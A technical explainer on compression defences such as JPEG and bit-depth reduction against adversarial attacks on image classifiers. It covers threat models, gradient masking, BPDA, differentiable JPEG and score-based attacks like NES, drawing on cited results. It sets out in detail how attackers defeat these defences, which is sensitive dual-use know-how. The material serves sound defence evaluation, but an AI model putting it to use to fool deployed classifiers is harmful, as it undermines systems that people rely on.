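# Compression defences against adversarial attacks that do not use model gradients

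## What is a compression defence, and what is an attack without gradients?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can often make them return the wrong class by making small, well-chosen changes to a picture's pixel values that a person would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. A compression defence tries to remove the perturbation by compressing every incoming picture with a lossy compressor such as JPEG, then decompressing it and passing the result to the classifier.

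Much of the appeal of compression defences is practical, since the compressor already exists, the classifier needs no retraining, and the extra step is quick. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-50, a common classifier, took 5 milliseconds per picture on its own and 8 milliseconds with JPEG in front. Whether the defence works is harder to say, because it depends on what the attacker can see. Some attackers have access to the network's internals and can compute its gradients, which measure how each pixel value affects the output. Others lack that access and have to send in pictures and watch the answers, or practise on a different model.

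### How much the attacker may change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture x′ that is a small distance from the original picture x and that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

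A "small" change is one whose size, measured by a norm, stays within a limit called the perturbation budget. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the picture. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change all the values at once, each by up to four levels. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

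The l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same two changes differently. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, switching one value from 0 to 1 has an l2 size of 1 and the largest possible l-infinity size, also 1. Changing every value by 4/255 has an l-infinity size of only 0.016 but an l2 size of about 6.1. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack, therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

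### The defended pipeline

Athalye and colleagues write the classifier as f and the preprocessing step as g, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). In a compression defence, g compresses and then decompresses the image x. A decent compressor changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x.

The attacker submits x′ and the system returns f(g(x′)). The budget limits the distance between x and x′ before compression. Any change g then makes to the perturbation does not count against the budget, even if g makes the perturbation larger, as JPEG can.

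### What JPEG does to a picture

The JPEG standard, ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), leaves the choice of colour space to the application. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual practice, in which the encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Because the eye is much less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, the encoder then keeps the colour channels at a lower resolution, which already discards some information.

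Next, the encoder splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 samples, subtracts 128 from each sample to centre the values on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform converts the 64 samples into 64 coefficients, each the amplitude of a fixed cosine pattern. The zero-frequency pattern is flat, and its coefficient gives the block's average level. The other patterns are increasingly fine ripples. Reversing the transform would recover the samples, apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

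The loss comes from rounding. A table assigns every coefficient a quantisation step, a whole number from 1 to 255. The encoder divides the coefficient by its step and rounds to the nearest integer; the decoder multiplies that integer by the step again:

stored integer = round(coefficient ÷ step)

restored coefficient = stored integer × step

The quality setting runs from 0 to 100, and lower settings make the steps larger. Fine ripples usually get larger steps than coarse ones because people notice their loss least. The encoder also packs the integers compactly into a file, but this packing is lossless and doesn't affect the defence. After multiplying the integers by their step sizes, the decoder reverses the transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the picture back to red, green and blue.

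Rounding erases most small changes to a coefficient but magnifies the few that cross a midpoint between multiples of the step. Suppose a coefficient is 37 and its step is 10. The encoder divides to get 3.7 and rounds to 4, and the decoder restores 40. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 39, it still rounds to 4 and comes back as 40, so the change has no effect. But if the clean coefficient is 34, it comes back as 30. Raising it by the same 2, to 36, makes it come back as 40, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 10.

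How far a budget of 4/255 can move a coefficient depends on how the attacker arranges the changes. If the 64 samples of a block each move by four levels with random signs, a typical coefficient moves by about 4, well under a quantisation step of 10. If all 64 move up by four levels together, the zero-frequency coefficient moves by 32, more than three such steps, and the other 63 coefficients don't change. Rounding may well remove a perturbation designed without JPEG in mind, but one of the same size that suits the quantisation table survives.

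### Other things to put in the place of g

Bit-depth reduction applies the same rounding without the transform. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, multiply pixel values between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, round, and divide by 2^i − 1, which leaves i bits per value. With three bits, only eight values remain, spaced about 36 apart on the original 0–255 scale. Xu and colleagues use the operation to detect attacks, by comparing the classifier's outputs before and after rounding. They do not recommend it as a defence on its own, because under one-bit rounding an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the rounding turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

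In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked one-bit rounding on a set of handwritten digits, with full knowledge of the defence. They found an adversarial example for every original picture, although the rounding raised the average l2 size of their changes from 1.38 to 3.86.

Learned compressors replace JPEG's fixed transform with neural networks, an encoder and a decoder that are trained together on photographs. Some, such as ELIC, are trained to use few bits and keep distortion low, where distortion is the distance between a picture and its reconstruction. Others, such as HiFiC, are also trained for realism, which is how closely the distribution of output pictures matches that of natural ones. A realistic compressor may discard the actual texture of some leaves and generate a plausible one. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that replacing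 detail in this way makes some learned compressors hard to attack.

### Where the idea came from

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) published the first careful test of JPEG as a defence, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They reasoned that natural pictures fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel grids, that a classifier has learned to behave sensibly only inside that slice, and that adversarial examples lie just outside it. Nobody knows how to project a picture back onto the slice. But nearly all the pictures in the standard datasets are JPEG files, so the set of JPEG pictures contains the slice, and compressing a picture again puts it back into that larger set. If perturbations point mostly out of the set, recompression should remove them. Das and colleagues later gave a simpler argument, that JPEG discards detail people do not see and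 so should also discard adversarial perturbations, which people do not see either.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested OverFeat, a classifier from 2013, on the validation pictures of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. OverFeat got 58% of the clean pictures right. They attacked the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the signs, and in one step moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the error. They then compressed the attacked pictures at quality 75.

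| Size of perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

At the smallest size, JPEG recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack. In one example, OverFeat correctly classified a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. After the attack, it classified the photograph as a rock crab with 93% confidence, and after JPEG, as an agama again with 96%. At 10/255, JPEG recovered 8 of the 49 points lost.

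Dziugaite and colleagues followed up the small-perturbation result with a control experiment. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixel positions and added them back. The shuffled changes had the same sizes as the real ones but a different arrangement, and accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, below the 23% with no treatment. So JPEG does not help merely by adding noise. They said they did not know why it helps, and they called JPEG "far from a solution".

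Das and colleagues then varied the JPEG quality setting on two sets of small images. Stronger compression removed more of the attack at first, but past a certain point the attacks succeeded more often again, probably in part because JPEG's blocky artefacts confuse the classifier.

In all these tests, the attacker computed gradients on f alone and ignored g. The results show that perturbations made for an undefended classifier often fail after compression, but they do not measure how well the defence works against an attacker who is trying to beat it.

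### What the attacker can see

For example, a traffic-sign classifier might run on a remote server, with a compressor that processes each image before it reaches the classifier. An attacker with full access has the classifier's weights and the compressor's code, and can compute gradients. Most papers call an attack with this access a white-box attack.

A score-based attacker has neither, but can submit pictures and read the probabilities the classifier returns, say 0.71 for "stop sign" and 0.20 for "yield". If a small change lowers the 0.71 to 0.70, the attacker keeps it and tries another. A label-only attacker sees only the words "stop sign". Most small changes don't alter that answer, so this attacker looks for the border between two classes, for instance by starting from a picture the classifier already gets wrong and repeatedly halving its distance to the original. Both attackers need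 many submissions, and the number the server allows is their query budget.

In a transfer attack, the attacker gets no answers from the target while building the perturbation. They build it on a substitute model, which they own or have trained themselves, and submit only the finished picture. This can succeed because networks with different designs and training data tend to make mistakes on the same adversarial examples. The attack uses the substitute's gradients, so "attack without gradients" here means an attack without the *target's* gradients. All of these attacks can also be called closed-box attacks, since the attacker cannot look inside the target system.

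Attackers can also combine the methods. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) studies an attacker who has some of the training pictures, asks the defended system to label them, trains a substitute model on those labels and attacks the substitute. The substitute imitates the compressor and classifier together. The paper compares this attacker with a weaker one who trains on the original labels and never queries the system.

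Mahmood and colleagues warn that a defence can survive an attacker with full access and still fail against one with less. This differs from cryptography, where a defence that survives full access survives the other attacks too. The difference arises because a defence can spoil the gradients (gradient masking) without removing the adversarial examples, which other methods can still find. They also found that designers of compression defences had seldom tested for this. The paper that introduced ComDefend, which compresses images with a pair of neural networks, reported no closed-box attacks. The paper that introduced Feature Distillation, a JPEG variant with specially chosen quantisation steps, reported one simple transfer attack that could not query the defence.

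### Three meanings of "black-box"

Most papers say "black-box" where "closed-box" would do, and the term has steadily caused confusion. It has been used for at least three kinds of attacker: one who does not know that the defence exists, one who queries the whole pipeline, and one who only transfers adversarial examples from another model.

Papers differ in what they mean by "black-box" and "gray-box". In the August 2025 paper by Räber and colleagues, a black-box attacker is unaware of the compressor but may still use the gradients of the bare classifier. The same group's April 2025 paper used "black-box" for any attack in which the gradients do not pass through the compressor. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used it for adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then shown, with no queries, to networks trained on transformed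 images. They called an attacker who has the weights but is unaware of the defence "gray-box", whereas in the August 2025 paper a gray-box attacker knows of the compressor and can run it forwards.

| Work | Its term | What the attacker works with | Contact with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räber and colleagues, August 2025 | black-box | gradients or outputs of the bare classifier | none |
| Guo and colleagues | gray-box | weights of the classifier | none |
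| Guo and colleagues | black-box | an ordinary ResNet-50 | none |
| Mahmood and colleagues | adaptive black-box | training pictures and a substitute | labels from the whole pipeline |
| Räber and colleagues, August 2025 | gray-box | gradients of the classifier | can run the compressor forwards |

Athalye and colleagues complained about this overloading in 2018. They chose to list what a defender might reveal or keep secret rather than redefine the words again. The list covers the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, any randomness, and whether the attacker may query the system and, if so, sees scores or only the top label. In their view, a believable threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and query access, which is more than the unaware attacker has.

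In the August 2025 paper, ResNet-50 with JPEG compression had an accuracy of 70.30% on undisturbed images and 65.68% under a black-box attack at 4/255. The black-box attacker did not know about the JPEG step. Attacks that accounted for it reduced accuracy much further, to 8.72% when they used gradients through a smooth version of JPEG and to 5.19% when they used gradients from a neural network trained to imitate JPEG.

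The sentence has much less support under the other meanings. The experiment involved no queries to the defended system, so it provides no evidence about score-based or label-only attackers. It is somewhat more relevant to transfer attacks, because the unaware attacker is in effect making one with a perfect copy of the classifier as the substitute. But it doesn't cover a transfer attacker who puts a compressor in front of the substitute before starting the attack.

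Räber and colleagues found an even wider gap in their April 2025 paper, on a test with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. With JPEG compression in front of the model and a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 99% in the case they called black-box and 28% when the gradients passed through the compressor. With no defence, accuracy was 6%.

Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences, which rebuild the image with some randomness and do not rely on JPEG, eliminated 60% of gray-box and 90% of black-box attacks. They wanted defences that still work when the adversary has information about them, but neither of their attackers knew which transformation was in use. Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge, including of the transformation, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

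## Why can compression stop a gradient attack without making the model robust?

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps of size α. After each step the attacker pulls back any value that has gone past the perturbation budget:

new picture = clip(old picture + α × sign(gradient))

With a compressor in front of the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole pipeline f(g(x)). JPEG makes that gradient zero.

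### Where the gradient goes

By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in a JPEG coefficient on the classifier's error is the product of two slopes, how fast the restored coefficient changes with the original and how fast the error changes with the restored coefficient. The first slope comes from rounding, whose graph is a staircase. With a quantisation step of 10, coefficients of 33.9, 34 and 34.1 all come back as 30, so the slope there is zero. The slope is undefined only at isolated midpoints such as 35, where the output jumps, so mathematicians say that the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".

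The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the zero derivative of JPEG's rounding step, so the result is zero for every coefficient in every block, however sensitive the classifier is. Every pixel therefore has a gradient of zero, and PGD started from the original picture returns it unchanged. Running this attack on the ResNet-50 with JPEG that Räber and colleagues tested would give a robust accuracy of 70.30% for any perturbation budget, the same as the accuracy on undisturbed pictures.

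*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop image generators from learning the faces in people's photographs by adding perturbations, which must survive the JPEG compression that social media sites apply. The paper measured the gradient through standard JPEG at quality settings of 50, 75 and 90, and found it was exactly zero at every pixel. The test used only four pictures, but the result follows from arithmetic, so a larger sample is hardly needed.

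The zero gradient is the true derivative of JPEG's rounding, but it describes only infinitely small changes, and attackers make changes of a finite size. Suppose an attacker may move a coefficient of 34 by up to 2, and the classifier switches to a wrong class once the value it receives passes 38. Without JPEG, the attacker can reach only 36 and fails. With JPEG rounding to the nearest 10, 34 becomes 30 but 36 becomes 40, so the attack succeeds. Compression has made this picture *easier* to attack, but PGD doesn't find the attack because the gradient at 34 is zero.

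Compression that stops a gradient attack without making the model robust is an example of gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that designers can mask gradients deliberately or accidentally, by removing them, making them too small or adding noise, and may then mistake the failed attack for robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that masking can make an attack fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations.

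### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a designer built the defence, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
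- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defence then makes another.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over. The gradient is then a product of many factors, which can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

JPEG at a fixed quality setting and bit-depth reduction both shatter gradients and do nothing else to them. A defence that randomly chooses a new JPEG quality setting for each picture also makes the gradients stochastic. Passing a picture through a learned compressor several times fits the description of the third kind, vanishing or exploding gradients. Räber and colleagues found that the apparent robustness of this repeated compression came largely from gradient masking. They also found that one learned compressor, Hyperprior,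 masks its gradients in a single pass.

Masking can also occur without preprocessing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident in training that they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The limits of floating-point arithmetic then produced zero gradients, so the classifiers looked robust. Using a different loss function, the measure of error that the attack tries to raise, overcame the problem.

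### Replacing the compressor with the identity

Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the pipeline, and the backward pass works from the error back to the pixels, multiplying slopes along the way. BPDA keeps the defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a smoother approximation in the backward pass.

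For a compression defence, the simplest replacement relies on g(x) ≈ x. The chain rule gives

gradient of f(g(x)) at x = (derivative of g at x) × (gradient of f at g(x))

The attacker treats g as if it were the identity function, which returns its input and has a derivative of 1. This leaves

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The attacker compresses the current image, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the compressed version, applies the step to the uncompressed image, and repeats. In the example above, the attacker computes the gradient at 30, finds that a higher coefficient would increase the error, and raises the original coefficient from 34 to 36. Compression then changes 36 to 40, which is the value the classifier receives.

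The derivation has a gap, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Rounding, for example, has a slope of 0, while the identity has a slope of 1. The approximation works because the restored value rises as fast as the input on average. When the input rises by a full quantisation step of 10, the restored value also rises by 10. The identity is therefore about right for changes of a step or more, but it overestimates the effect of smaller changes, many of which rounding erases.

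Athalye and colleagues concede that each step of BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Keeping the real defence in the forward pass matters because each gradient is then computed from the image the classifier actually receives. When they used the differentiable replacement in both passes against two other defences, the attack became many times weaker in one case and useless in the other.

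Fardin and colleagues used the identity only for JPEG's rounding step and kept the other steps exact, so every pixel had a non-zero gradient. In the backward pass, this is nearly equivalent to replacing the whole compressor with the identity, because the decoder's inverse transform and colour conversion cancel the encoder's.

### A JPEG with slopes

Before BPDA had a name, Berkeley researchers had already beaten the JPEG defence by writing a smooth version of JPEG. The work appeared in 2017, in Shin and Song, *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*. Most of the format needs no alteration, since the colour conversion and the cosine transform are linear and the encoder can shrink the colour channels by averaging squares of four values. Only the rounding is a problem. If u is the coefficient divided by its quantisation step, Shin and Song replace round(u) with

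round(u) + (u − round(u))³

The cubic approximation round(u) + (u − round(u))³ is never more than 0.125 away from true rounding, and its slope is 3(u − round(u))². The slope is zero when u is a whole number and rises to 0.75 at the midpoints. A coefficient of 34 with a step of 10 gives u = 3.4 and a slope of 0.48, while a coefficient of 3 with a step of 100 gives u = 0.03 and a slope of 0.0027. Approximating rounding with the identity would give both a slope of 1. The cubic concentrates the attack on coefficients close to a midpoint, where a small change can alter the rounded value.

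One experiment attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, computing gradients through a smooth approximation of JPEG and then testing the attacked pictures with a real JPEG encoder at quality settings of 75, 50 and 25. Even without an attack, JPEG compression at quality 25 lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 60.2%.

The hardest test was a targeted attack, in which the classifier had to return one chosen class out of 1,000. With ten steps and an l-infinity budget of 7/255, the attack succeeded on these shares of the pictures:

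| Attacker's gradients came from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bare classifier | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| smooth JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| all four versions together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attacker who ignored JPEG compression at quality 25 succeeded on one picture in a thousand, while one who accounted for it and the other settings succeeded on 691 in a thousand. Perturbations made for quality 25 alone (middle row) fit its quantisation steps so closely that they nearly always failed on the undefended classifier. Shin and Song avoided this by combining the gradients for all four versions of the classifier, giving more weight to whichever version the picture was fooling least.

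Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern at smaller budgets. At 3/255, accuracy behind JPEG at quality 25 was 44.2% when the attacker ignored the compression and 10.6% when the attacker used the combined gradients. (Fardin and colleagues describe their 2026 work as the first, to their knowledge, to make perturbations survive JPEG by sending gradients through a differentiable version of it, but Shin and Song did that nine years earlier.)

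*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) found that earlier smooth versions of JPEG, including Shin and Song's, left out several steps where real JPEG rounds or limits a number. For example, real JPEG requires the quantisation table to contain whole numbers within a fixed range. These omissions matter most under strong compression. Adding the missing steps brought the output closer to real JPEG than the best earlier version, by 9.51 decibels at strong compression and 3.47 on average.

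### How good does the replacement have to be?

A poor replacement weakens the attack, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Räber and colleagues tried several replacements on the same ResNet-50 with JPEG, using a perturbation limit of 4/255 and ten attack steps. Accuracy was 18.70% when the attack used the identity and 5.19% when it used a neural network trained to imitate JPEG, so testing only the identity would have overstated accuracy under attack more than threefold.

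Ten attack steps were also too few. With 400 steps through smooth JPEG, accuracy on a sample of 5,000 pictures fell from 71.02% without an attack to 1.44% at 2/255 and 0.26% at 4/255. JPEG therefore offers almost no protection at these budgets against an attacker who has full access and runs enough steps.

Räber and colleagues also tried an attack that did not use the classifier and instead chose changes that would make JPEG distort the picture as much as possible. Accuracy stayed at 68.67%. JPEG can magnify a perturbation, but the attacker still needs the classifier's gradient to know which distortions will cause errors.

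An attack can work better with the plain identity than with a trained imitation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) attacked BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations, including JPEG compression, to each picture. BaRT's accuracy on clean pictures from ten ImageNet classes was 88.10%. At a budget of 16/255, attacks that used a trained imitation for most of the transformations reduced accuracy to 52.32%, while using the plain identity instead reduced it to 36.49%. The strongest attack reduced it to 25.24% by using exact gradients for the transformations that had them and trained imitations for the rest.

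The imitations were small networks in which each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. They had also trained on unaltered pictures, whereas in BaRT they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. When several transformations are applied in a row, one bad imitation can make the gradient useless for the whole chain. JPEG alone is easier to imitate because it works on small blocks and always produces the same output from the same picture, which probably explains why the trained network worked so well for Räber and colleagues.

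The usual advice is to use exact gradients whenever possible. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives this advice because approximate gradients can send an attack in the wrong direction and make a model look less vulnerable than it is. The advice is sound for defences made of neural networks, but it doesn't work for JPEG, whose exact gradient is zero. An evaluator testing JPEG has to choose an approximation and should probably try more than one.

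### The 2018 test case

Guo and colleagues argued that a good defence should be non-differentiable, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient through it, and random, so a perturbation has to work for every possible draw. JPEG meets only the first condition. They tested it at quality 75 alongside three-bit rounding, random cropping and rescaling, and two more elaborate methods that meet both conditions.

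Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and finds a picture that agrees with the rest while keeping differences between neighbouring pixels small. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5 by 5 pixel patches cut from clean photographs, so the result contains no pixels that the attacker altered. For each position, it finds the patches that best match the incoming picture and, in the random version, picks one of the ten closest.

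"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" measures the size of an attack as the l2 norm of the change divided by the l2 norm of the picture. In its "gray-box" test, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Total variation minimisation and quilting kept accuracy at 30–40%, where the most that could be expected was 76%. For the "black-box" test, the network was retrained on transformed pictures and given the same adversarial examples. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even at a size close to 0.08.

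Before any outside criticism, Guo and colleagues themselves described JPEG and bit-depth reduction as weak defences against an attacker who had the weights of the retrained networks but ignored the transformation. In that setting, the best of the other methods classified up to half the images correctly. Their headline figures of 60% and 90% are therefore little evidence of how well JPEG works.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results on another classifier, Inception-v3, then attacked each defence with a method suited to it. They used BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Cropping is random but has gradients, so they used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them. They combined the two techniques against total variation minimisation and quilting, which are both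 random and non-differentiable.

The attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class for each picture, and all of them succeeded, even against the strongest defence. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the perturbations. Its summary table lists a normalised l2 distance of 0.005, while the text gives 0.01 on Guo and colleagues' scale, the smallest size they had considered. Both are several times smaller than the perturbations quilting had appeared to withstand. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the defence might hold up better if the attacker did not fully know the quilting process.

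The weakness in Guo and colleagues' defence was common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the same 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

### What a successful closed-box attack proves

Someone who holds a model's weights can also do everything a closed-box attacker can. They can run the model on their own computer and read its scores, or only its labels, as often as they like. They can train a substitute model too, though they have little need of one. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the closed-box attacker as a special case of the attacker with full access. For the same pictures and the same perturbation budget, it follows that

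accuracy under the best full-access attack ≤ accuracy under any closed-box attack

Suppose a defence keeps 80% accuracy under PGD but only 67% under a closed-box attack. An attacker with full access could also run the closed-box attack, so the best full-access attack must leave 67% or less, and the PGD result overstates the defence's robustness. Either the evaluator ran PGD badly or the defence masks its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list closed-box attacks outperforming full-access ones as a warning sign.

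Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which of a series of thresholds it exceeds. Like JPEG's rounding, this makes the output change in steps rather than smoothly. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under their own full-access attack at a budget of about 8/255. Yet they also found that adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was evidence of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for an earlier adversarially trained network without the encoding.

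Mahmood and colleagues warn that a defence can survive an attacker with full access to the model and still fall to a weaker one. This is true of the attacks that people actually run, but not of the best attack that someone with full access could make. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to a full-access attacker implies robustness to a closed-box attacker. That holds if "robustness" means that *no* full-access attack succeeds, but a failed PGD run shows only that one attack failed.

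Queries can detect the effect of a change even when rounding makes the gradient zero. Instead of using the slope at 34, a score-based attacker can submit the picture with the coefficient at 34, then at 36, and compare the two scores. The compressor restores the coefficient as 30 the first time and 40 the second, which changes the classifier's output. Finding a useful change among thousands of coefficients may take many queries, but a zero derivative does not prevent it.

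Evaluators still use the comparison as a routine check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied it to several families of classifier on small-image datasets, using SPSA, which estimates a gradient by making random changes to the input and comparing the outputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, which the paper rightly concludes was masking its gradients. The paper also says that SPSA's weakness *confirms* the absence of masking in the others, but the test can't establish that. SPSA used only 16 random samples for most gradient estimates, and a query attack that weak could easily do worse than PGD even on a model whose gradients are partly masked.

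Query attacks have their own weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues note that score-based attacks can fail when the system thresholds its outputs, and that the query attacks of 2019 did poorly against randomised models. If PGD and a query attack both fail, the evaluator has ruled out only those two attacks, at the settings and query budget used, and still has to look for a better one.

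## Can an attacker who sees the model's scores search through the compressor?

An attacker who can read the model's scores can search through a compressor if the changes they try are large enough to push coefficients across rounding thresholds. Some well-known score-based attacks try much smaller changes and did badly against JPEG, while JPEG barely hindered others that use the whole perturbation budget at every step.

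### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who lacks the gradient can estimate it from the model's scores, one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises a value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and divides the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two values. The gradient has one entry for every value in the picture, and each entry takes two queries, so estimating it once for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries.

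Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the values at once. NES draws a random direction u, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and queries the picture on both sides of x:

estimated gradient = average over directions of u × [F(x + su) − F(x − su)] ÷ 2s

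F is the loss, which the attacker computes from the returned scores, so it includes the compressor's effect. The probe width s sets how far the queries lie from x. Each direction u shifts the estimate towards u if the loss is higher on the +u side, and away from u if it is lower. The attacker then takes a normal PGD step, using the estimate in place of the gradient.

Targeted attacks with NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures against an undefended Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255) and a median of 11,550 queries. A variant that used only the top class and its probability succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also used this variant on Google's commercial image labeller, which returns scores for only some of its labels, and made it label a picture of skiers as a dog.

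Each estimate is very poor. For a smooth loss, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the cosine similarity between this kind of estimate and the true gradient as about √(n/(D + n − 1)), where n is the number of random directions and D is the number of values in the picture. A similarity of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. For 50 directions and a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, it is 0.014. The attack still works because many slightly helpful steps add up.

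### What noise does to a staircase

NES does not estimate the slope of F at x. It estimates the slope of the *average* of F over a cloud of noisy pictures centred on x:

average loss at x = ∫ F(y) × p(y) dy

where p is the normal density of width s centred on x. Moving x moves the cloud, so x appears in p but not in F(y). To find how the average changes with x, one therefore differentiates only p, which is smooth, and this multiplies it by (y − x)/s². Writing y as x + su gives

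slope of the average = average of F(x + su) × u ÷ s

The formula contains no derivative of F, so the average has a usable slope even if F is a staircase. (Querying in pairs, at x + su and x − su, leaves the expected result the same and makes the estimate less noisy.)

Now take a single coefficient x and a compressor that rounds it with quantisation step q. The restored value jumps by q whenever the coefficient passes a threshold b. With noise of width s, the coefficient lands above b with a probability that rises smoothly as x rises, at a rate of φ((b − x)/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density. Each threshold adds q times that rate:

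slope of the averaged restored value = sum over thresholds b of (q/s) × φ((b − x)/s)

Suppose q is 10 and x is 30, midway between the thresholds at 25 and 35. With s = 1, both thresholds are five standard deviations away. φ(5) is about 0.0000015, so the slope is 10 × 2 × 0.0000015, or about 0.00003. With s = 5, they are one standard deviation away. φ(1) is 0.242, so these two thresholds contribute 2 × 2 × 0.242 = 0.968 to the slope, and the next two, at 15 and 45, bring it to about 0.99.

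| Probe width s, for a step of 10 | Slope midway between thresholds | Slope at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Noise half as wide as the step smooths the staircase into almost a straight line with a slope of 1. BPDA uses the same slope when it replaces the compressor with the identity function, but the NES attacker gets it without knowing there is a compressor.

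Averaged over all positions of x, the slope is 1 for any probe width. A narrow probe concentrates the slope near the thresholds, so the attacker still gets a signal from the few coefficients close to one. But most of the fine-ripple coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, which is also why JPEG files are small. Zero is midway between two thresholds, so a narrow probe gets little signal from these coefficients.

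The calculation is exact for one restored coefficient. It is only a guide to the loss of the whole pipeline, because the noise changes every coefficient at once and the classifier responds to them nonlinearly.

### Probe widths and JPEG's steps

JPEG's quantization steps at quality 75 are large compared with the usual probes. At this setting, most encoders halve the entries in the JPEG standard's example tables. The 64 steps for the brightness channel then range from 5 to 61, and half of them are 29 or more.

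Ilyas and colleagues used a probe width of 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale. The cosine transform does not change the width of independent noise, and mixing red, green and blue into brightness reduces it by about a third. A typical brightness coefficient therefore moves by 0.17, while the smallest step is 5. Cheng and colleagues used a narrower probe for their own attacks, which typically changes each pixel value by 0.0001 and a brightness coefficient by about 0.017. At these widths, the smoothed slope midway between thresholds is practically zero.

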